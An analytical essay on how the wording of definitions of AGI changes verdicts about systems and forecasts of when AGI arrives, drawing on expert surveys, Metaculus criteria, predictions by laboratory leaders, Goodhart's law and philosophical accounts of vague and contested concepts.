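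Toby Walsh made a similar prediction, telling Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. One such thing would show that Astra doesn't match *all* human mental abilities, the standard he mentions, but it would hardly matter under a definition that requires only *most* of them.

Rebecca Johnson told the same magazine that Astra hasn't achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason instead supports the conclusion that nobody can establish whether Astra has achieved AGI.

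## How the wording of a definition changes a forecast

People who judged GPT-6 Astra by different definitions of AGI reached different verdicts, and different definitions also lead to different predictions of when AGI will arrive. Two forecasters whose dates are 20 years apart may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may be predicting different events.

### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

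In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals during the previous year. The group used two wordings to ask when machines would outperform people at everything (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

| | Question about tasks | Question about occupations |
|---|---|---|
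| Name of the milestone | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
| What has to be possible | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Researchers who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

For both questions, researchers were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

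Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 50% chance within 20 years. To get the dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. If three researchers put the chance by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average for that year is 50%, though only one of them chose that figure. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement.

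The two milestones are logically close because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do a plumber's job. If anything, the milestone for occupations should come first, since it leaves out tasks that nobody does for a living. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asks whether researchers really expect people to make little use of AI for generations after it can do everything better than they can, even while it does the AI research.

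Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, researchers had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.
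- Researchers may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.
- They may have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines, despite the instructions.

Some indirect evidence supports the last explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of such forecasts, describes full automation in this survey as requiring "economic deployment", which the question explicitly excluded. If specialists in forecasting can misread the question this way, busy respondents probably can too.

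The gap also appeared in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 352 researchers gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138, but gave 2061 as the date for all tasks. In 2022 the dates were 2164 for full automation and 2060 for all tasks.

Another change of wording seems to have had little effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey that asked about machines able to do "every or almost every task" that people can do now. "Almost every" is an easier standard, and the definition doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people. Yet respondents gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060, almost the same date as in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. The groups of researchers differed, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that many respondents have a general idea of "human level" in mind and don't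 weigh every word of the definition.

The form of the question affects the forecast even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, some researchers named the year by which they thought AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others estimated the chance of this happening by certain years, and their answers implied that it would reach 50% in 34 years.

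Newer surveys have had trouble with wording too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of experts and the public run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise its report after publishing early results because of an error about how it had framed one question. The question involved predicting other people's judgements, which is easy to confuse with predicting events. For example, a panellist who is sure that a quarter of the panel will eventually call progress "rapid" doesn't necessarily think rapid progress has a 25% chance.

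### How Metaculus makes AGI a question with an answer

Forecasting websites try to avoid such confusion by writing down in advance what would settle a question. Metaculus, where anyone can submit a forecast, has two well-known questions about general AI. The weaker one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), opened in January 2020. The stronger one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), followed in August. Each requires a single system to meet four criteria.

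| Type of ability | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
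| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learning or physical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using a robot |

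The reference groups also differ. The tasks in the weaker definition should be easy for a typical college-educated person, while those in the stronger definition need only be possible for some people.

In October 2025 the median forecast was August 2027 for the weaker question and October 2033 for the stronger one. The choice of criteria therefore changed the forecast on the same website by about six years. By 15 March 2026 the median for the stronger question was September 2032, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki.

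In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weaker criteria as met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires one system to meet all the criteria, and he credited three different models. The SAT criterion also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which would be hard to verify for a model trained on much of the internet. A strict judge could therefore reject Mollick's count, even though a newer model could probably pass all three tests.

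The best language models already average more than 90% on the exam in the stronger question. But Metaculus still listed that question as open in March 2026, so no system had met all four criteria by then. Assembling the model car is one obstacle, since robots still fail at many ordinary tasks.

### When a system meets the criteria but little changes

Metaculus first presented the weaker criteria as a definition of "an artificial general intelligence", but the question's title now refers only to "weakly general" AI. Meeting these criteria, like passing the bar exam, is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. GPT-4, for example, could do well on the SAT without any lasting memory.

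If one system passes all four tests, Metaculus can settle the question and score every forecast, but the event may not be one that most people care about. Making the criteria harder at the last moment would be unfair to forecasters who had predicted the original event. Adding a separate, stronger question avoids this problem. Barnett did so years before GPT-4 was tested on the SAT, so no one can fairly accuse him of raising the standard in response.

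The stronger question may have the same weakness. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, people betting play money put the chance that it is at 76%. Only a handful of people took part, and the market's creator will decide the answer, so the figure is little more than a few people's opinion. The creator's worry is still reasonable, because a system might meet the criteria while being too rigid to develop any truly new abilities.

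Conversely, an AI system might take over most scientific research before anyone gets a robot to build the model car. Forecasters also have to guess when somebody will bother to run each test. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one person bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. That was a sensible way to bet, but it depended on the question's specific requirements more than on how intelligent AI would be.

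### Dates from laboratory leaders

The heads of AI companies rarely attach criteria like these to their predictions.

| Who | What they predicted | When |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human | By the end of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Possibly one to two years after early 2026, or considerably later |
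| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI, with no definition in the quoted remark | "Could arrive in 5 years", said in early 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Early forms of superintelligence, with no stated threshold | Possibly within a couple of years of February 2026 |
| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | A fully autonomous AI researcher, to be defined later | By March 2028 |

Musk's prediction comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and Hassabis's from Todd.

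We can sometimes tell whether two people disagree about how fast AI will progress without knowing their exact definitions of AGI. Someone who expects a harder goal to be reached by a certain date must, to be consistent, expect any easier goal it includes to be reached by then too. Amodei's powerful AI would almost certainly count as AGI under the standards DeepMind's researchers use, so if he expects it by 2028, he must also expect their kind of AGI by then. If Hassabis expects AGI only in about 2031, the two men disagree about how fast AI will progress. However, both hedged their predictions, and "could arrive" isn't the same as "will probably arrive", so they may disagree by less than three years.

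Comparing two forecast dates is less informative when the earlier date is for the easier goal. If OpenAI builds an autonomous AI researcher in 2028 and DeepMind achieves AGI in 2031, both companies could have been right about how fast AI would improve.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives separate forecasts for defined milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Since the same people made both forecasts at the same time, the difference between them comes from the milestone being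 forecast.

Keeping a definition fixed also makes it easier to see when forecasters change their minds about the speed of progress. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, using the same definition, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

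Forecasts of "superintelligence" also depend on how the word is defined. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. The AI Futures Project uses the word only for AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as those humans exceed the median professional. If the median professional scored 50 on some test and the best human scored 80, a superintelligence would have to score 140. AI could therefore outperform every expert and still be well below this standard.

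Some people in the industry now avoid the broad terms. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies call for ways to slow development if necessary. They name one milestone, the automation of AI research, and don't mention AGI.

### Which forecasts can be scored

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Several questions came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

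| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
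| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

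Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is therefore too broad for 2025 forecasts, though it fits his evidence about 2026 better.

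Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger had marked only one of five settled predictions as correct by September 2026, which appears to conflict with his view. But it selects the "loudest" predictions, and one of the four failures is Geoffrey Hinton's old forecast about radiologists. It also marks a prediction as missed if it comes true a few months late, whereas Todd considers how late it was.

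Wording affects these grades too. The ledger lists Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025 as missed, but the grade could depend on whether the prediction meant code at Anthropic or code worldwide. Musk's prediction was also vague, but it was easier to reject because AI at the end of 2025 was still plainly worse than people at some mental tasks.

In a March 2025 article, Todd had also argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Nobody can judge that forecast yet because the deadline hasn't passed, and when it does, people may still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The article's core claim was more specific. It said that four drivers of AI progress would all keep working through 2028, and Todd could report that they have so far.

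Those grades don't show how far to move a forecast date for AGI. FrontierMath scores came close to Todd's forecast for 2030 more than three years early, but AGI won't necessarily come three years early too. Over the same period, he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment.

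## Whether a definition can be both measurable and meaningful

Forecasters can settle a bet about a FrontierMath score but may never settle one about AGI. A sceptic could argue that this problem affects every definition of AGI:

1. The laboratories define AGI by comparison with human performance.
2. Human performance varies with the people, the tasks and the conditions.
3. A definition therefore has to fix all of these by choice.
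4. The choices that make a definition testable leave out what people cared about.
5. So no definition of AGI is both measurable and meaningful.

A definition is measurable if independent testers would reach the same verdict, and meaningful if people want to know the verdict.

### Whether a definition has to rest on choices

The first premise is broadly true. *Pathways to AGI* finds the human comparison in the definitions of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, though parts of Amodei's "powerful AI", such as its millions of copies, have no human equivalent. But the conclusion covers every definition, not just those of the laboratories, and Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence doesn't mention people. The sceptic can reply that their formula still depends on the choice of reference machine, since changing it can reverse the ranking of two agents. The argument therefore requires only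 that somebody has to decide what to measure, whether or not the standard is human.

*HumanVQA* supports the second premise, since people's average score on the same questions about pictures depended heavily on the conditions.

The third premise follows whenever someone wants to test a definition that compares AI with people. DeepMind makes these choices openly in its plan for measuring ten mental faculties. Other definitions leave the choices to whoever applies them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort the comparison allows. A company that makes this claim about its AI can settle these details after seeing its results.

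### What physical units had that AGI lacks

Physical units also began as choices. In the 1790s French scientists defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. The Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water, and James Watt based horsepower on the work of a horse. Romero and colleagues defend their human-based scales with such examples, arguing that many units rest on consensus and that mental abilities could have units too. They are right that a convention can support a good measurement, so the third premise doesn't establish the conclusion by itself.

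Horsepower is named after horses, but it measures something that exists without them. Watt set one horsepower at 33,000 pounds lifted one foot in a minute. Differences between real horses don't affect the unit, because it depends only on weight, height and time. If an AI system is "as good as the median lawyer", we have no similar way to express its ability without referring to lawyers.

Temperature is a closer parallel, because people built thermometers before they understood what temperature was. Early thermometers containing different liquids could agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but differ by several degrees in between. Even so, they usually agreed on which of two baths was hotter. Physicists later developed a theory that defined temperature without reference to any particular liquid, which let them correct the readings. AI tests might now be at the stage of those early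 thermometers, with a better theory still to come.

For that to be true, different tests should at least rank AI models in roughly the same order. Krakauer found that models that did well on one of his five central tests tended to do well on the others, but all five tested knowledge, mathematics, science or programming. Dhar and colleagues found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI puzzles did not necessarily have higher ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

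Tests can also give different results for how close a model is to people. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as professionals in most GDPval comparisons but on very few of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, probably because the two tests cover different kinds of work. If two thermometers in the same bath differed that much, we would want to know why before using either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that DeepMind's levels, the AGI score and Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency are "three quantities", not three estimates of one. No current theory connects them, though a future one might.

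A definition of AGI also needs a threshold, which a unit of measurement doesn't supply. We can measure a woman's height in metres and still have to decide what height counts as tall. Some thresholds mark a real change, such as 100 degrees Celsius, where water boils at normal pressure. Nobody has found a similar change in AI systems when they reach the median human score.

### Why a good test can stop working

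The fourth premise fits several definitions. GDPval makes the definition in OpenAI's charter easier to test, but it leaves out a lot of paid work, including all manual work. Yet a definition can leave something out and still be useful. A threshold of 38°C for fever misses some people who are seriously ill, but doctors use it because they know roughly how fever relates to illness. The sceptic needs to show that a testable definition of AGI would leave out so much that it would be of little use.

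Goodhart's law gives the sceptic a better argument. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments rely on them to control the economy. People now usually put the law more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Suppose a model's score on a test is the sum of its general ability and its preparation for that test. If no developer has prepared for the test, a model that scores 60 has more general ability than one that scores 50. To raise the weaker model's score, its developer could work on general ability for a month and gain two points, or work on the test's format for a month and gain ten. After two months of work on the format, the model scores 70 and appears better than the other, though its general ability hasn't changed. Two testers would still agree on the score, so it remains measurable,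 but it is no longer a good guide to general ability.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly complain in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025) that definitions based on test scores encourage developers to build systems that beat the tests without necessarily being useful. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse people who announce AGI of confusing such scores with flexibility in the real world.

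Saturation causes a different problem. By November 2026, the best scores of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of that test, were all above 97%. Scores that close no longer distinguish the best systems well, whether or not anyone prepared for the test. Testers can write a harder version, but Romero and colleagues point out that the old human baseline is then of little use. Scores on different versions aren't comparable either. The best entry in a 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't mean it was worse than a system that scored 50% on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

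Chollet has proposed a definition that doesn't depend on any single test. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes his view that AGI will have arrived when it "becomes outright impossible" to create tests that are easy for humans but impossible for AI. Developers can't prepare for a test that doesn't exist yet, so the definition is a good defence against Goodhart's law. But it makes it less certain whether AGI has arrived. If nobody had found such a test for a year, one researcher might conclude that it had while another kept looking.

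Testers can also keep their tasks private, draw new ones for each round, or choose tasks that people want done. If a developer improves a model's transcription of medical appointments to win a contest, hospitals still get better transcripts. Goodhart's law is a bigger threat to tests such as grid puzzles, whose results matter mainly because they may predict other abilities. Any claim of generality involves such a prediction, because nobody can test a system on everything.

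The fourth premise therefore identifies a real difficulty, but it doesn't hold in every case. An employer could list the 40 kinds of project it runs, test an AI system on a hidden sample and have independent judges mark the work. If the judges agreed, the result would be measurable and would matter to that employer. A sceptic could fairly reply that success on 40 kinds of project isn't *general* intelligence. But a government could do the same with a much wider range of work, so the conclusion that no definition can be both measurable and meaningful is too strong. Meeting both criteria is hardest when one definition has to cover every task and serve everyone who uses the term.

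### Using AGI as a vague term

Many useful words have no exact definition. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to the Bay Area as a driver's destination. Someone leaving New York can head there without deciding between San Francisco and San Jose, and the region's uncertain borders don't affect the first thousand miles.

People can agree on clear cases of a vague term without agreeing on a threshold. Some philosophers accept a statement about a vague term if it is true wherever someone could reasonably draw the line. A man with no hair, for example, is bald by any standard. Similarly, a pocket calculator isn't AGI by any serious definition, and a machine that learned and did everything better than every person would satisfy nearly all of them.

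The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term AGI used to be helpful in this way but no longer is. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and argues that today's AI meets some people's definitions and falls well short of others'. One person may use AGI to mean OpenAI's o3 with tools, while another means AI that could run civilisation without humans. If she is right, people now need to specify which kind of AI they mean.

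Toner suggests that speakers name the specific change they expect to matter. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips. These are more informative than "AGI", although testers would still have to decide which humans to compare an adaptable AI with. She thinks "superintelligence" is still useful as a direction because it is further away, but by her reasoning the word will become less useful as AI gets closer to it.

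### Whether AGI is contested or just confused

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie thought some arguments about words could be reasonable even if they never ended. He discusses art, democracy and social justice, and imagines teams competing at a game like skittles, with no official judges and no points. One team bowls for speed and another for accuracy, and each team's supporters say their team plays best. Gallie gives seven conditions for an essentially contested concept, and AGI meets some more clearly than others.

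| Gallie's condition | Whether AGI meets it |
|---|---|
| The term credits someone with a valued achievement | Usually, since companies present AGI as a goal |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as breadth, skill and learning |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes, since Agüera y Arcas emphasises breadth and Chollet emphasises learning |
| Changing circumstances can alter the achievement in unpredictable ways | Yes, especially if it depends on which work is valuable |
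| Each side knows that others use the term differently and defends its own use | Often, though Huang gave no definition to defend |
| All sides accept the same original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses helps to develop the achievement | Partly, since it has led to a wider range of tests |

The last two conditions are meant to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one. The human mind is the obvious candidate for a shared example, but Goertzel and Pennachin deliberately left humans out of their definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves open whether AGI meets this condition.

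*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that rival definitions may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word". If one person says that a model does most jobs well and another says that it learns slowly, both can be right. If they are arguing only because both properties are called AGI, they can resolve the dispute by specifying which property they mean.

But some of the disagreement would remain, because people also disagree about which abilities are worth building and rewarding. *Unsocial Intelligence* says the variety of definitions is "not a bug" for this reason. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* mentions a similar argument that disagreement over the meaning of privacy lets the concept adapt to new technology. Gallie himself accepted that such competition could be too harmful. Endless argument may be good for philosophy, but OpenAI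 and Microsoft once had a contract that required them to settle what counted as AGI.

### Replacing AGI with a more exact concept

Another philosopher, Rudolf Carnap, recommended replacing an "inexact, prescientific concept" with an exact one when a task requires more exactness (quoted in De Benedetto, 2023). He called this explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four aims for the replacement: it should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful, and as simple as the other three aims allow. Temperature is a good replacement for "warm". The same water can feel warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but it has one temperature, and scientists can use it to predict how the water will behave.

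Exactness can come at the expense of similarity. Dhar and colleagues want researchers to stop measuring intelligence and measure generality, starting with a model's average performance across a range of tasks. Because two models with the same average may fail on very different tasks, they also propose a measure of how widely a model's successes are spread across levels of difficulty. For tasks at separate levels, their formula becomes:

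Γ = 1 ÷ √(Σ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h))

Here Γ is generality, h is a level of difficulty, ψ(h) is the model's success rate at that level, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it completes. Suppose there is one task at each level from 1 to 10.

| Levels at which the model succeeds | Γ |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.32 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 0.16 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.11 |

The first model scores higher than the second because it reliably does every task up to a certain difficulty. But the third model, which can do every task, gets the lowest score. The formula is exact, but it doesn't measure what people mean by generality.

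A corrected formula would still need a justification. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) uses the example of fairness in machine learning, where choosing a metric helps decide what "fairness" should mean. Similarly, the AGI score and Chollet's definition could both be good replacements for the concept of AGI, for different purposes. There would be no stronger reason to call one of them "AGI" than the other, and using the name for both would bring back the original confusion.

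### Giving up AGI as a research goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors, argues that a better definition wouldn't be enough. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People assume that they agree on a goal because they use the same word.
- Vague concepts lead to weak experiments and claims that nobody can refute.
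- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money, fashion or luck determines which goals they pursue.
- They rely on a system being "general" to put off deciding what it is for.
- They leave out other disciplines and the people whom AI will affect.

The paper recommends more specific goals, a greater variety of them, and a larger role for outsiders in choosing them. It considers the objection that better definitions could avoid the traps, and accepts that DeepMind's levels help to separate disagreements about goals from disagreements about risks. It still argues for dropping AGI as a goal, because a single unifying aim conflicts with variety and because the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

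The case for specific goals is convincing, since researchers can tell much more easily whether they have made progress on a named problem. But if the field wants one overall goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is even harder to measure than AGI. And even if researchers dropped AGI as a goal, they would still need to discuss it while companies spend heavily to build it.

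### Whether AGI would be a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan go further, arguing that building AGI wouldn't be a milestone. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapons, whose explosions anyone could see and whose effect on the war was immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Businesses would still need to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise, which took decades with electricity and computing.

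They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each:

- Definitions based on impact, such as OpenAI's charter, describe the world as well as the system. An AI can't do all of a medical researcher's job if society doesn't let it run experiments on people.
- Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to test, because a machine can pass a test of behaviour without working as people do.
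- Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on tests that developers can learn to beat.

They also distinguish capability, which belongs to an AI system, from power, which depends on what people let it do. Amodei's definition of powerful AI combines the two by including both proving theorems and ordering materials.

Forecasters who expected AI to have no large effect on GDP have been right so far, which is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that economic effects come slowly. But a threshold can be useful even if nothing changes suddenly when someone crosses it. A driver just over the legal alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but the police need a limit. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, but at the time a declaration could have changed Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI.

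They concede a more important exception, which is that AI's effects might change suddenly if it could improve itself without limit. They want early warning of this, but add that definitions of AGI don't capture it, because a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse. This is a good reason to monitor the automation of AI research directly, as Toner also suggests.

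### A framework for judging definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), by J. E. Aguilera Briones, takes a different approach. It doesn't propose another definition of AGI. Instead, it offers a framework called DAF-AGI for deciding whether a definition is suitable for public decisions, such as when a regulation or contract should take effect. It grades each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

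1. Whether competent testers could agree on the result.
2. Whether the definition requires breadth, and stops a company from choosing the tasks after seeing its results.
3. Whether it makes clear if a system has to act autonomously.
4. Whether it specifies the standard, including any people used for comparison.
5. Whether results remain comparable over time.

The framework applies these criteria to five families of definition and to the view that no single definition is possible or desirable.

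| Family | Testable | General | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at many mental tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Mental abilities (the AGI score) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
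| Skill acquisition (Chollet and ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| No single definition | Low | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

Aguilera Briones doesn't combine the grades into a total, because that would hide the differences between definitions. A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who would gain from its verdict, who decides whether a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it. According to the audit, the definition in OpenAI's charter was written by a company with a stake in the verdict, nobody has the job of certifying AGI, and only the company can revise the wording. ARC Prize is a nonprofit with public rules, but it controls its own tests. Aguilera Briones doesn't treat a stake in the verdict as evidence that a definition is wrong.

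Aguilera Briones then considers the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the first family could support this claim. The AGI score also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but it requires a system to match that adult in all ten domains. The claim therefore uses a demanding comparison group without requiring a match in every domain. The framework can still reveal this mismatch, although its evidence about AI systems is now out of date.

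The grades are less reliable, because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and says that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same grades. Another scorer could reasonably give the AGI score "partial" for testability instead of "high", because people who grade AI systems with it can choose their own tests and publish their own estimates. The AGI score also gets "high" for a clear standard, although nobody has given the full set of tests to a sample of well-educated adults.

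The criteria are also more useful for judging whether a definition is measurable than whether it is meaningful. Aguilera Briones accepts that a "high" grade for testability doesn't establish that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. The grades depend on the framework's purpose too. A regulator who wanted early warning of danger might accept some false alarms, but false alarms would be a serious fault in a definition that decided when a contract ended.
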